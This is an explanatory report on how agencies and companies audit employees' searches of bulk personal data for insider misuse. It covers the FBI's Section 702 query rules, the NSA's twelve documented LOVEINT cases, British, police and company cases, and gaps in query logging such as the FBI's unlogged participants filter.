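# Automated auditing of intelligence data searches for insider misuse

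## Insider misuse of bulk data and how an audit of queries works

Intelligence agencies, police forces, hospitals and companies keep large stores of personal data that their employees can search. Insider misuse means using that access for purposes other than the job, such as looking up a former partner's phone calls. Automated auditing uses software to check the records of past searches and flag those that may have been improper. The software ranges from a simple check that the user filled in a form to a language model that analyses the user's stated reasons. Most of the detailed public evidence concerns a single US surveillance programme. US law requires agencies to record many of the searches they make in it, Justice Department lawyers review those searches, and the government has declassified much of the resulting paperwork.

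### Bulk data, queries and tasking

Bulk data is any large store of communications or personal records, most of them about people who are not suspected of anything. An analyst searches it by running a query, which looks for a term such as a name, phone number or email address. The system returns whatever matches, including the text of messages and metadata, such as who contacted whom. In its 2026 booklet *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, compares running a query to finding a particular message in an inbox. Some systems also accept a long list of terms at once, so one employee's decision can produce thousands of queries.

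Tasking a phone number or an account means ordering the ongoing collection of new communications from it, while a query only retrieves communications the agency already holds. In the American programme, three trained analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) review every proposal to target someone, and the Justice Department later reviews a record of every targeting decision.

An insider can abuse either power, but misuse of a query is easier to hide. Tasking involves several people and ends in a demand to a company, whereas one person can run a query alone in seconds unless the rules require prior approval. The person searched for has no way of noticing. Often the only trace is the query log, which records who searched, when, with what term and for what stated reason.

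### Section 702 and its query standard

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. The targets must be non-Americans whom the agencies reasonably believe to be outside the United States and expect to hold or exchange foreign intelligence. American phone, email and cloud companies must hand over the targets' communications. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes the arrangement as programmatic, meaning that a special court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISA Court), approves the rules for up to a year at a time and lets the agencies choose the targets. Officials estimate that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to the anoni.net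 community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

The agencies may not target Americans, but the store still includes messages that Americans exchange with targets. If a target in Beirut writes to a cousin in Detroit, the agencies also get the cousin's replies. They call this incidental collection, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence concedes in its booklet that they have found no accurate way to estimate how much of it occurs. Although the agencies choose their targets one by one, they collect a very large body of private correspondence, some of it belonging to people who merely know a target.

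The NSA, the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Counterterrorism Center and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) are the four agencies that can search this material in its raw form, before applying the procedures that protect Americans' details. The FBI received the communications of only about 3.67 percent of targets in 2024, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). It has still drawn most of the scrutiny, largely because of its U.S. person queries, which are searches with a term that identifies an American citizen, resident or organisation. Between 1,500 and 2,500 FBI employees searched Section 702 data in the year from April 2024. The FBI's U.S. person queries fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024. They rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to a letter to Congress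 reported in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

The FBI's *Querying Procedures Used by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2024) require each search to meet a three-part test called the query standard. The purpose of the search must be to retrieve foreign intelligence. The person running it must have a specific factual basis for believing that it is reasonably likely to do so, which rules out hunches and routine vetting. The search must also be reasonably tailored to avoid retrieving other information unnecessarily. For a U.S. person query, the employee must first record the facts in a written justification, and a supervisor or an FBI attorney must approve the search, except when there is a risk of death or serious injury.

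Of these requirements, purpose is the hardest to check. An auditor can judge the design of a query from the search term and compare the stated facts with a case file, but only the user knows the purpose. Yet purpose is the requirement that a search for private reasons violates. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2021) quoted the government's description of the standard, under which a query must "not be run for personal or improper reasons".

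Section 702 has lapsed, but collection under it continues. Congress has always given the law an expiry date. It renewed the law for two years in April 2024 and, after a short extension, let it lapse on 12 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), a transition rule keeps existing court orders in force until they expire, along with the statute's rules and the court's oversight of them, and the FISA Court had reportedly approved the programme for another year in March 2026. That approval lasts until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target.

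*Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported on 18 November that supporters of the programme hope to restore it sooner by attaching it to the annual defence bill. The programme had not been renewed by 4 December 2026. The main dispute is whether agents should need a warrant before they search for an American. A warrant would require an outside judgment before the search, whereas an audit takes place after the user has seen the results.

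The FBI's query rules quoted above date from 2024. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court found them unchanged in its *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Outsiders cannot yet check whether the latest approval altered them, because the March 2026 opinion is still secret. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, sued on 24 November to obtain it.

### Personal, careless and directed misuse

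Personal misuse is knowingly searching the data for private ends. The standard example is an analyst who enters his ex-wife's phone number to see whom she has been calling. Intelligence workers have a slang word for this, LOVEINT, and the NSA has acknowledged several cases.

Careless noncompliance is breaking a rule without meaning to. Until mid-2021, the FBI's main search systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General describes employees who searched that data without intending to or knowing that they had. Others misunderstood the query standard or made typing errors.

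Directed misuse is an improper search that superiors order or approve. The best-known American precedent predates Section 702 and concerns surveillance in general. In the 1970s, the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, found that the executive branch had consistently watched people inside the country without warrants because of their political views. With a modern database, the same conduct would mean an employee searching for names at their office's request.

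An audit that works well against carelessness checks for missing approvals, wrong labels and thin justifications. An analyst who searches for his ex-wife's number can pass these checks by filling in the form carefully. He falsely writes that the number has been in contact with a target, and his entry may well look tidier than those of his honest colleagues. To catch him, an auditor would need information that isn't on the form, such as his former address or the fact that the number has nothing to do with his assignment. But an audit based on personal ties would miss a careless search of thousands of strangers.

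Misuse directed by superiors can defeat both designs. The search fits the employee's assignment, the supervisor has signed it, and it does not look unusual if the whole unit is doing the same thing. The choice of subjects across many searches might expose the misuse, for instance if it includes a run of journalists or opposition politicians, but the auditor has to be someone those superiors cannot overrule. US law partly addresses this by requiring the FBI's Deputy Director to approve searches for elected officials, candidates and media organisations, among others, and by barring political appointees from taking part in the approval.

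Some real queries are hard to classify. The Inspector General lists a batch of queries on people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, and another on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The stated fault in both was that the users lacked a specific factual basis for expecting to find foreign intelligence, which places the queries under carelessness or misunderstanding. But the search terms in the log would have been the same if a superior had ordered the searches out of political interest.

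Official statistics also obscure personal misuse because they count all noncompliant queries, meaning searches that break a rule for any reason. Agencies report even typing errors to Congress and the FISA Court. The Inspector General found that the FBI's noncompliant queries had dropped substantially after the 2024 reforms and that most of the remaining ones came from administrative mistakes such as typos. These findings are good evidence that staff now understand the rules better, but much weaker evidence about personal misuse, because people who search for private reasons have a strong incentive to avoid such mistakes.

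### The parts of an audit

An audit starts with a record of each query. For every U.S. person query, the FBI must record the search term, the date and the user's identity, and keep these records for at least five years. It also keeps the written justification and the approval. A search that is never logged can't be audited, and such gaps do occur. The American Prospect (2026) reported that the FISA Court has told agencies to re-engineer certain filter tools so that they follow the query rules.

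The audit then compares the search with a rule or with a normal pattern. Checking a rule gives a definite answer, such as whether the user's training is up to date or the required approval is on record. Comparison with a pattern is less definite. Software might compare the analyst's searches with his own past work or with his colleagues' searches, and flag that he has spent two years on shipping fraud and has now looked up a private number in his home town. He may have a good reason, so an unusual search is grounds for asking him about it. A broken rule may also be just a mistake.

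The audit then flags some of the searches for closer review, and somebody has to decide how many. One option is to review them all. The Justice Department does this with the FBI's U.S. person queries because the 2024 law requires it to audit each one within 180 days, which is feasible with a few thousand queries a year. Hospitals and police forces whose staff open records all day can hardly do the same, so they need software to select what a person will review. The NSA combines human review with machine learning when it audits past queries, according to the Director of National Intelligence's booklet, which doesn't describe how the system works or what misuse it has detected.

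A person then reviews the flagged search. At the FBI, an internal auditing office and the Justice Department's National Security Division, which reviews the bureau's queries from outside, each do some of this work. A reviewer who reads only the log entry can tell whether the stated facts would justify the search if they were true. To find out whether they are true, the reviewer has to check the case file or ask the supervisor or the analyst, and will probably learn about the ex-wife only if somebody asks.

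The review ends with the employee cleared, retrained or punished. Since 2023 the FBI has imposed escalating consequences on employees who repeatedly break the query rules through negligence, and it refers reckless or intentional misconduct to its Inspection Division. The National Security Division must also report every violation it finds to the FISA Court, whatever happens to the employee.

Somebody other than the auditors has to check the audit. For Section 702, the court, Congress and inspectors general do this, but in varying depth. For the 2025 review, the Inspector General's staff interviewed 26 people and read many documents, but they did not assess individual queries. They relied on the National Security Division's judgment of which queries had broken the rules, so they would also have missed any improper search that the division had wrongly judged compliant. Auditors and overseers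 can also misuse their own access to the data. Under the FBI's procedures, the query standard does not apply to searches that support oversight by the National Security Division or the inspectors general, or to many of the searches that the FBI runs to audit its own staff. An auditor's searches should therefore be logged and reviewed by someone else.

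## Documented cases of misuse and how each was discovered

The most detailed public list of personal misuse comes from the NSA. In August 2013, during the controversy over Edward Snowden's disclosures, Senator Charles Grassley asked the agency's inspector general for details of every case of intentional misuse, including how the agency had discovered it (Townhall, 2013). The inspector general, George Ellard, replied on 11 September with a letter listing 12 substantiated cases since the start of 2003 (NSA, 2013). He also reported two open investigations and a further allegation under review.

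### The twelve NSA cases

The list covers all of the NSA's signals intelligence (its interception of communications), and several cases predate Section 702. Some employees ran queries, and others targeted phone numbers for collection. The case numbers below are Ellard's, and the delay is the time from the start of the misuse to its discovery.

| Case | What the employee did | How it came to light | Delay | What followed |
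|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queried his own home number and his girlfriend's | Own report before a polygraph | About 7 years | Retired before discipline |
| 2 | Tasked his girlfriend's number for about a month | Polygraph and interview | About 2 years | Retired before the investigation ended |
| 3 | Tasked a number from her husband's phone and collected his calls | Own report to NSA Security | Same year | Resigned before proposed dismissal |
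| 4 | Tasked nine women's numbers and listened to calls | One woman's suspicion, passed on by another government employee | About 5 years | Suspended without pay, then resigned |
| 5 | Targeted three foreign women | Not stated | Not stated | Resigned before discipline |
| 6 | Accessed the communications of two foreigners | Polygraph | Not stated | Reprimand and 10-day unpaid suspension |
| 7 | Tasked the numbers of her boyfriend and other foreigners | Own report during another investigation | Same year | Resigned before discipline |
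| 8 | Queried six email addresses of a former girlfriend | Audit | 4 days | Demotion, two months on half pay |
| 9 | Repeatedly queried his girlfriend's number | Report by an internal compliance office, method not stated | Up to about a year | Resigned before proposed dismissal |
| 10 | Searched for information on a target's relative in the US | Audit | Same year | Written reprimand |
| 11 | Queried his wife's communications | Review of audit logs | Same year | Demotion, half pay, loss of access to classified information |
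| 12 | Queried a country's phone numbers to practise its language | Review of audit logs | Same year | Suspension of access |

Audits or log reviews uncovered four of the 12 cases. Admissions or polygraph examinations revealed five, and another person's report revealed one. Ellard did not explain how the agencies discovered the other two. In case 9, the report came from the NSA's compliance office, so an audit may have contributed.

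Ellard's descriptions of cases 8, 10, 11 and 12 all mention an audit or its logs, so by his account audits uncovered a third of the known cases. Some press counts were lower. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, found only two cases clearly attributed to an audit or other internal check.

### Why some cases took days and others years

In 2005, on his first day with access to the collection system, a member of the military searched for six email addresses belonging to an American former girlfriend. A review of the audit records at his site found the queries four days later, the quickest discovery among the documented cases. He testified that he had wanted to practise on the system and had not read any American's email. The reviewers had a definite rule to check his queries against, because he was not authorised to search for an American.

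Case 9 also began in 2005 at a site in the United States but continued into 2006. The employee searched many times for the number of his girlfriend, a foreign national, and twice for her name. NSA analysts routinely search for foreigners, so her number may not have stood out in the log.

The same difference affected an automatic check in case 1. In 2004 an employee stationed abroad entered his home phone number and that of his girlfriend, a foreign national. The system blocked the first search because the number belonged to an American, but it allowed the second and showed him the metadata. The software could recognise a protected category of person but apparently had no information about whom the user was dating. The employee disclosed the search in 2011, shortly before a polygraph for his periodic security vetting. Ellard mentions no audit that flagged it during those seven years.

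Case 4 lasted from about 1998 to 2003. An employee working abroad tasked the numbers of nine foreign women and listened to their conversations. He also used call chaining on one number to identify the numbers it had been in contact with, and then tasked those as well. Twice he collected an American's communications in the process. The case came to light because a woman with whom he was having sexual relations suspected that he was listening to her calls. She happened to work for the US government and told another employee, who reported it.

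All four cases discovered by audit involved queries. Audits uncovered none of the four employees whom Ellard describes as tasking a number (cases 2, 3, 4 and 7), even though tasking should leave a longer trail than a single search. Three of these four cases predate Section 702 and the targeting checks that agencies now apply under it. With so few cases, the pattern may be a coincidence, but it gives no reason to assume that the older audits were good at detecting improper tasking.

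Audits exposed all three military members on the list but only one of the nine civilians. Seven of the civilians worked abroad, and Ellard credits none of their cases to an audit. Military units may have reviewed their logs more closely, or civilians at foreign sites may have worked with less supervision.

Another possible explanation is that auditing improved. Ellard attributes none of the five cases that began before 2005 to an audit, but audits found four of the six that clearly began in 2005 or later. (He gives no date for the misuse in case 6.) This comparison is biased in favour of the later years, because audits tend to find a search soon after it happens, while a confession may take years. For example, Ellard's 2013 letter could not include misuse from 2009 that an employee would first admit at a polygraph in 2015.

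Polygraphs played a part in three of the 12 cases, sometimes only because an employee expected to take one. They make many errors, but they gave the NSA a source of information that did not depend on the logs, which most other organisations lack. US law bars most private employers from using lie detectors on their staff, so a company must rely more on its records and on complaints.

### The reasons employees gave

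Eight of the 12 cases involved a spouse or a current or former partner (cases 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8, 9 and 11). Ellard does not describe the relationship in cases 5 and 6. The remaining two had no romantic element, so software that looked only for searches on romantic partners would have missed them. In case 10, an analyst reading the communications of a legitimate target learned that the target had a relative in the United States and looked for information about the relative. In case 12, a military member used a country's phone numbers to study a language.

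Three employees gave security reasons for their searches. The man in case 2 wanted to know whether his girlfriend was involved with local officials or anything else that might get him into trouble. The woman in case 7 told investigators that she routinely entered the numbers of foreigners she met socially, to make sure they were not "shady characters" and to help the agency's mission. The man in case 9 gave a similar explanation for the numbers he searched, and said he searched for his own name to find out whether anyone was discussing his travel.

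These explanations may have been partly sincere, since people with security clearances do have reason to worry about foreign contacts, and an agency might want to check some of them. But the employees decided on their own to check people they had personal relationships with. This makes auditing harder, because each employee could have written a justification that mentioned a foreign national and a security concern without stating anything false.

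The employee in case 3 suspected her husband of being unfaithful after finding a foreign number in his mobile phone. She tasked the number and obtained recordings of his calls. She reported herself to NSA Security in the same year, after returning from her foreign post.

### What happened to the employees

Seven of the 12, all civilians, left before the agency disciplined them. Two retired and five resigned. Associated Press' *NSA watchdog details surveillance misuse* (2013) described workers being allowed to retire before being disciplined "in nearly every case", which overstates how many retired. The other two civilians received reprimands, one with a suspension, and all three military members lost rank, pay or access.

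Audits appear to lead to punishment more often than confessions do. All four employees exposed by audits faced some sanction, compared with one of the other eight. The main reason is probably that three of the four were in the military, where members cannot simply resign to avoid a penalty.

Prosecution is harder to trace. Ellard records referrals to the Justice Department in six cases (1, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 11), but gives the department's decision only for case 1, which it declined to prosecute. For cases 2 and 9, the surviving records did not show whether anyone had made a referral. Grassley asked Attorney General Eric Holder what had happened to the referred cases, and Holder promised in January 2014 to answer soon. More than a year later, Grassley was still writing to ask, according to Techdirt's *DOJ Still Won't Admit If It Took Any Action Against NSA Analysts*.

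The missing outcomes also matter to developers of auditing systems, who need past cases with reliable labels. If an employee leaves before the investigation is complete, the agency may never establish how many searches he made or which systems he used. In case 2, the man retired before the inspector general had finished. An abandoned investigation may leave a record of one admitted search and no finding about the rest.

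### Later disclosures about the NSA

Disclosures after Ellard's list included more personal searches at the NSA, such as searches for people an analyst had met through an online dating service and for a prospective tenant. Checking searches against an employee's family or household would be unlikely to catch either kind, because the analyst had only just met the people or was about to do business with them.

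Analysts also continue to report their own violations. An NSA inspector general's review of queries from early 2019 included one breach that came to light this way, according to *Declassified Report Reveals NSA Broke Surveillance Rules*, by the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group in Washington.

The government's regular compliance assessments give much less detail about individual cases than Ellard's letter. The Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) prepare them for Congress and the FISA Court at least every six months. ODNI's *29th Semiannual Assessment of Compliance with Procedures and Guidelines* (2025) covers June to November 2022. Improper NSA queries of Section 702 data rose by 7.7 percent from the previous period, but the number of them is classified.

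Like the FBI's figures, that total includes both typing errors and more serious faults, such as searches for Americans that the agency's lawyers had not approved. Personal misuse would most naturally fall under one category in the assessors' breakdown, queries that "lacked a foreign intelligence purpose". The discussion of NSA queries gives no examples from this category, so it is unclear whether these were searches for information about girlfriends or something more innocent.

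The assessors identified no case of an NSA analyst intentionally breaking the rules on dissemination, which govern the sharing of Americans' information in reports. When discussing queries, they refer to human errors and mistakes with no discernible pattern, but they make no equivalent statement about intent. This omission is weak evidence that somebody deliberately misused a query, but it means the assessment cannot support a claim that nobody did.

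Case details may become scarcer. ODNI (2025) said the assessment it released in July 2025 used a shorter format for readability and focused on overall trends rather than specific incidents. The assessment also appeared more than two and a half years after the events it covered. Trends may be enough for overseers who want to know whether the agencies broadly follow their rules, but they are of little use for working out how an audit could have caught a particular person.

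### British intelligence databases

British disclosures show a more mundane kind of misuse. Britain's domestic, foreign and electronic intelligence agencies (MI5, MI6 and GCHQ) hold bulk personal datasets, such as travel or financial records. Privacy International, a London campaign group, obtained internal documents about these datasets through a court case.

Privacy International (2018) published an MI6 staff newsletter from September 2011, which warns that database users had recently looked up addresses to send birthday cards, checked passport details for personal travel and searched for family members for personal reasons. A longer quotation in The Independent adds that staff had found the database convenient for looking up colleagues' details when filling in forms. Three months before the newsletter, MI6 had changed the log-on screen to remind users that misuse could be a criminal offence.

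These users wanted to save themselves some trouble, and many probably saw nothing sinister in it, but each search for a birthday address went through other people's private records. MI6 also prohibited searches for oneself. Its 2014 guidance, reported by The Intercept (2016), gave the example of an officer who uses the database to remember where he has travelled, when he could check the stamps in his passport. Two of the NSA employees had also searched for themselves, one by phone number and one by name.

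Another British problem was staff keeping access to data after they changed jobs. Mark Waller, who oversaw the agencies as Intelligence Services Commissioner, described an MI6 officer who used bulk data after moving to a post that did not require it. According to HuffPost UK's *MI6 Agent Granted 'Unacceptable' Access To Data Finds Intelligence Watchdog*, the officer had a legitimate work purpose but still received a breach notice. Waller considered the agency's failure to withdraw the access more serious than the officer's conduct. An oversight letter that Privacy International (2018) also released mentions two breaches by users who had changed roles, and explains that someone had to update access restrictions by hand whenever a user changed roles.

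The available totals are small. *Investigatory Powers Bill* (Anderson, 2016), a government-commissioned review of bulk surveillance powers, reports that MI5, MI6 and GCHQ detected 13 failures to follow the handling rules for bulk personal datasets between June 2014 and early February 2016. Eight were organisational, such as loading a dataset before anyone had authorised it. The other five were acts by individual staff, two at MI5 and three at MI6, and the agencies disciplined five people. GCHQ reported no individual breaches.

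A parliamentary committee had already reported in March 2015 that every agency had disciplined or, in some cases, dismissed staff for inappropriate access to personal data. GCHQ had dismissed only one person for misusing its systems, according to The Next Web (2015). Neither set of figures shows how the agencies found the misuse. MI6 told its staff that it had monitoring in place, and Waller called that system strong. But in a 2010 policy paper, MI6 acknowledged that its bulk data operations had "no external oversight" at the time, so the only account of the earlier years is the agency's own.

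### Police and company databases

Police misuse is better documented, partly because far more people have access and personnel records sometimes become public. In 2016 Associated Press reporters collected disciplinary records from state agencies and large police departments across the United States. They found more than 325 cases between 2013 and 2015 in which employees were fired, were suspended or resigned after misusing databases. More than 250 other cases ended in reprimands, counselling or similar measures. The reporters considered these numbers an undercount because departments differ in what they record and release.

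Officers can also misuse licence-plate readers to track people. These roadside cameras photograph passing cars, and an officer can enter a plate to see where the car has been. In 2023 the police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, looked up his former girlfriend's car 164 times and her new boyfriend's 64 times over about four months. In November 2025 Georgia investigators arrested the police chief of Braselton on charges that included using such cameras to stalk and harass people. Both cases involved chiefs, who in small departments are often the people who would review the search logs.

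The Kansas searches were so repetitive that a simple count of searches per plate could have exposed them. An officer who looks up an ex-wife's address once, before driving to her house, may do more harm but leaves only one entry among thousands of routine ones.

Companies have had similar cases. Google dismissed an engineer in 2010 for looking into the accounts of teenagers he knew, after complaints from outside the company. His job required him to enter the company's systems frequently, which made the misuse harder to notice. Google then announced that it would spend much more time auditing its logs. Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang report in *An Ugly Truth* (2021) that Facebook dismissed 52 employees between January 2014 and August 2015 for abusing their access to user data, many of them men looking up women. In 2018 Facebook dismissed a security engineer after an outside consultant publicised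 messages in which he had apparently boasted to a woman on a dating app about his ability to track people.

US prosecutors allege that in 2015 a Twitter engineer looked up data from more than 6,000 accounts on behalf of Saudi officials. Western intelligence officials had warned the company about a Saudi attempt to recruit him. When managers confronted him, he admitted looking at user data and said he had done so out of curiosity, the same reason the NSA employee in case 1 gave. An auditor who accepted that explanation would have missed the alleged espionage.

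In 2022, members of the internal audit team at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, obtained location-related data from journalists' accounts to try to learn which employees were leaking to them. ByteDance acknowledged this in December, after press reports and an investigation by an outside law firm, and dismissed four people. The searches served a company inquiry, so they are closer to directed misuse than to the NSA cases. An audit run by the same team would have been unlikely to expose the searches.

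### Why the known cases are a biased sample

The cases above are only those that became known, and undetected cases may be quite different. The NSA's director at the time, Keith Alexander, told senators that 12 cases in ten years amounted to "essentially, one per year". According to *NSA employee spied on nine women without detection, internal file shows*, a press report from September 2013, the real number could be far larger. The Center for Public Integrity suggested that the total was low either because NSA employees were extraordinarily well disciplined or because the audits were poor at catching misuse.

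The list in Ellard's letter does not show the audits' detection rate, meaning the share of all misuse that they caught. Audits uncovered four of the 12 known cases, which is a third of all misuse if there were no other cases, but 4 percent if there were 100 in total. The letter also does not give the number of employees with access or the number of searches they ran, so it cannot be used to calculate how common misuse was.

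How these cases surfaced gives some reason to suspect there were more. Admissions depend on an employee who feels guilty or fears a polygraph. The discovery of Case 4 depended on a woman's suspicion, but a person whose phone records an analyst looks up once has no reason to suspect anything. An employee who searched a few times, told no one and stayed calm at the next polygraph would not be on the list. Nor would an employee whose explanation satisfied the investigators, because Ellard counted only cases in which they had established intent.

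Some misuse also leaves no usable record. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told the Senate in January 2026 that the FBI had used one method of searching Section 702 data without following the required procedures. She said the government neither tracked nor audited those queries, so their number and violation rate remain unknown (Goitein 2026, *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*). The FBI's known violations have fallen since 2024, but that count excludes these searches.

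All 12 entries on Ellard's list describe individuals acting on their own initiative, which is what Grassley had asked about, and none describes misuse ordered by a superior. The inspector general would have learned of an improper search that a superior had ordered only if someone in the office recognised it as improper and reported it.

This bias carries over into any software built from past cases. A program trained on searches that earlier audits caught will learn to find similar ones, such as an unauthorised query for an American's email address. The cases that employees confessed are more useful for testing, because the audits had apparently missed them. But there are only a handful of these cases, and they leave out anyone who never confessed.

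## What query logs record and which searches they miss

An audit depends on the query log, and US law specifies what the FBI must record when an employee searches Section 702 data for an American. Even so, an unknown number of FBI searches were never logged, and others were logged under the wrong label.

### The fields in an FBI query log

For each U.S. person query, the 2024 law requires the FBI to keep the search term, the date, an identifier for the employee and the written justification. The FBI's own systems ask for more, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. The user must state whether the term identifies an American, whether that person belongs to a sensitive category such as politicians or journalists, and who approved the search and when. An invented entry might look like this:

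| Field | Invented entry | Source of the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Query term | +1 313 555 0142 | 2024 law |
| Date | 14 May 2025 | 2024 law |
| User | Employee 48213 | 2024 law |
| Written justification | Number exchanged six calls with the target of an open counterintelligence case between 2 and 9 May. Likely to hold messages about the target's US contacts. | 2024 law |
| U.S. person term | Yes | FBI system |
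| Sensitive category | None | FBI system |
| Approving attorney and date | J. Smith, 13 May 2025 | FBI system |

The Justice Department receives these logs from the FBI and reviews them every week. Its reviewers examine the four fields that the law requires, according to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. Since September 2023, FBI employees have had to type the justification before running a search. Previously, they could run the search first and justify it before opening the results.

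One justification can cover searches for many people. If agents find a terrorist's phone with fifty contacts in it, an analyst can search for all fifty numbers as a batch and give a single reason. If the analyst added his ex-wife's number to the list, that reason would appear to cover her too. An FBI attorney has to approve every batch, but may not know whose numbers are in it. The FBI ran 673 queries in batches in 2024 and 3,486 in 2025.

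The user field also may not identify the person who wanted the results, because someone else may have run the search. FBI employees aren't allowed to search Section 702 data themselves purely for evidence of a crime. Where the law allows such a search, for instance to find material that prosecutors must give to a defendant, technical staff run it and pass on the results. The FBI ran 1,081 searches of this type with U.S. person terms in 2025. If the log names only the technician, an auditor needs the original request to find out who asked for the search.

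A query log records every repeat of a search, but the FBI's public totals count each term once, however often employees search for it. The Kansas police chief who looked up one car 164 times would have added only one to a total compiled this way.

None of the four required fields shows what the employee did with the results. The FBI can reconstruct some of this. In the autumn of 2024, for example, it reported to the FISA Court that employees had run 348 searches purely for evidence of a crime and had opened the contents of communications after 62 of them. The FBI's internal auditors also check whether a user sorted, filtered or searched within the results, but for about ten years one way of filtering left no record.

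### The participants filter

The filter had been part of the FBI's main system for storing and searching Section 702 data since 2014. After running an ordinary query, an employee reviewing the results could use a menu or search bar to choose a case file, or a target's phone number or email address. The system then listed the "participants", the people who had been in contact with the target, and at least in the menu it showed how often each one appeared. The employee could pick a participant and read that person's messages.

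If the target is a man in Beirut who writes to a cousin in Detroit, the log would record the search for the man, the date and the employee's identifier, but not that the employee then picked out the cousin.

Justice Department lawyers have no access to the system, but they sometimes watch FBI employees use it during visits to field offices. They noticed the filter on one such visit in August 2024 and promptly told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. They then watched how it operated and consulted the FBI's technical and legal staff. By February 2025, according to the court, they had concluded that each choice of a participant ran a new query with that participant's account as the search term, rather than just sorting the existing results.

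Each use of the filter on an American should therefore have had a written justification, an approval and a log entry. The system had never prompted users for a justification or approval, or logged these uses, so the department had no historical data for counting or checking the searches. The FBI switched the filter off in February 2025 on the department's instructions. Later that year, after the department found that a redesigned version complied with the rules, the FBI switched that version on. It records every selection as a query and shows the user the standard prompts.

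The legal duty to record U.S. person query terms dates from 2018, so the gap lasted about seven years after Congress tried to close it. The department regularly reviewed the FBI's queries during that time. Reading more log entries would not have revealed the filter, because the system did not treat its use as a query.

### Narrowing a lawful search or starting a new one

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff think the privacy risk was minimal because, except in rare cases, the filter returned only messages that the first search had already found. The Justice Department reasoned similarly that if the first query was proper, "most, but not necessarily all" of the filtered queries would probably have met the query standard too.

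Critics consider each use of the filter a new search of an American's messages. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) describes the filter as a tool that let the FBI query the data "under the radar". It also argues that the reported fall in U.S. person queries in 2024 rests on incomplete data. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told The American Prospect that Congress should redefine a query to cover any search made to find an American's information, wherever it is stored.

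The two sides are mostly answering different questions. The first reading concerns how much the employee could see. If a lawful search had returned 4,000 messages, he was free to scroll through all of them, including the cousin's, and the filter saved him time. The second concerns his decision to look at one particular American, which requires a specific factual basis under the query standard.

To detect personal misuse, an auditor most needs to see whom the analyst chose to look up. In case 10 on the NSA's list, an audit caught an analyst who had searched for a target's relative in the United States. If he had picked the relative from an unlogged list of participants, the log would have contained only a proper search for the target.

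The Justice Department found no sign that employees had used the filter to search for people in the sensitive categories, but it was unlikely to find any without records of the filter's use.

### The FISA Court's opinion of March 2026

The FISA Court addressed filtering tools again in its opinion of 17 March 2026. Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the opinion is still classified, although the legal deadline for releasing it passed in September. The public knows about its contents only from a summary prepared for Congress and from press reports, some based on anonymous sources.

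The firmest evidence is the summary, a set of unclassified talking points quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse*. According to the talking points, the government's "proposed approach" to certain technical capabilities "could present deficiencies". The government had until 16 April to appeal or to correct the problems. The quoted passages don't identify the capabilities, but a person who spoke to Nextgov/FCW anonymously said they are filtering tools used by the FBI, the NSA and other agencies.

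Other details rest on press reports alone. The New York Times reported that the agencies must re-engineer the tools, because narrowing the results to an American's messages turns a search about a foreign target into a U.S. person query. Nextgov/FCW had not confirmed this independently. According to VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), WIRED reported in October that the filters let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the required approvals, justifications or records. The Brennan Center, relying on the Times and The Washington Post, says that the CIA has similar tools. It also says that the FBI was using a second filter resembling the one it had switched off, apparently with the Justice Department's approval.

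If these reports are right, the court has adopted the critics' reading, at least for some tools, and the published query totals for 2025 are also incomplete. Goitein told The American Prospect that she did not know how analysts identify particular Americans in the lists. It is also unclear from the reports whether the FBI's redesigned participants filter is among the tools the court criticised, or how much the agencies have changed those tools since.

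### Mislabelled queries

An employee can also leave a misleading log entry, because the person running the search decides whether to label the search term as American. Only that label triggers the written justification, the attorney's approval and the Justice Department's automatic review. Without it, the department will see the search only if one of its periodic reviews covers it.

In the year beginning April 2024, the department examined about 11,200 queries that employees had labelled as foreign. Of these, 498 were a random sample from across the FBI, and the rest came from reviews of 18 field offices and one headquarters division. Of all the queries examined, reviewers found that 66, or 0.6 percent, were actually U.S. person queries. In 59 of those 66 cases, the user had not obtained the approval required for a U.S. person query.

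One employee who relied on outdated guidance made 37 of the 66 errors. Excluding that employee, the error rate would fall by more than half, to about 0.26 percent. Most of the known mislabelling appears to come from misunderstanding, and the Inspector General treats it as a problem of inaccurate records. The rate is weak evidence of how common deliberate mislabelling is, because partial reviews are much more likely to catch someone who mislabels searches repeatedly than someone who does it once.

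Suppose that reviewers check a random 5 percent of all searches labelled as foreign. An employee who mislabels a single search, such as a man checking on his ex-wife once, has a 95 percent chance of avoiding review. With 37 mislabelled searches, the chance that none is reviewed falls to 15 percent (0.95^37). The reviewer also has to notice that the label is wrong, which is easy for a phone number with an American country code and much harder for an email address.

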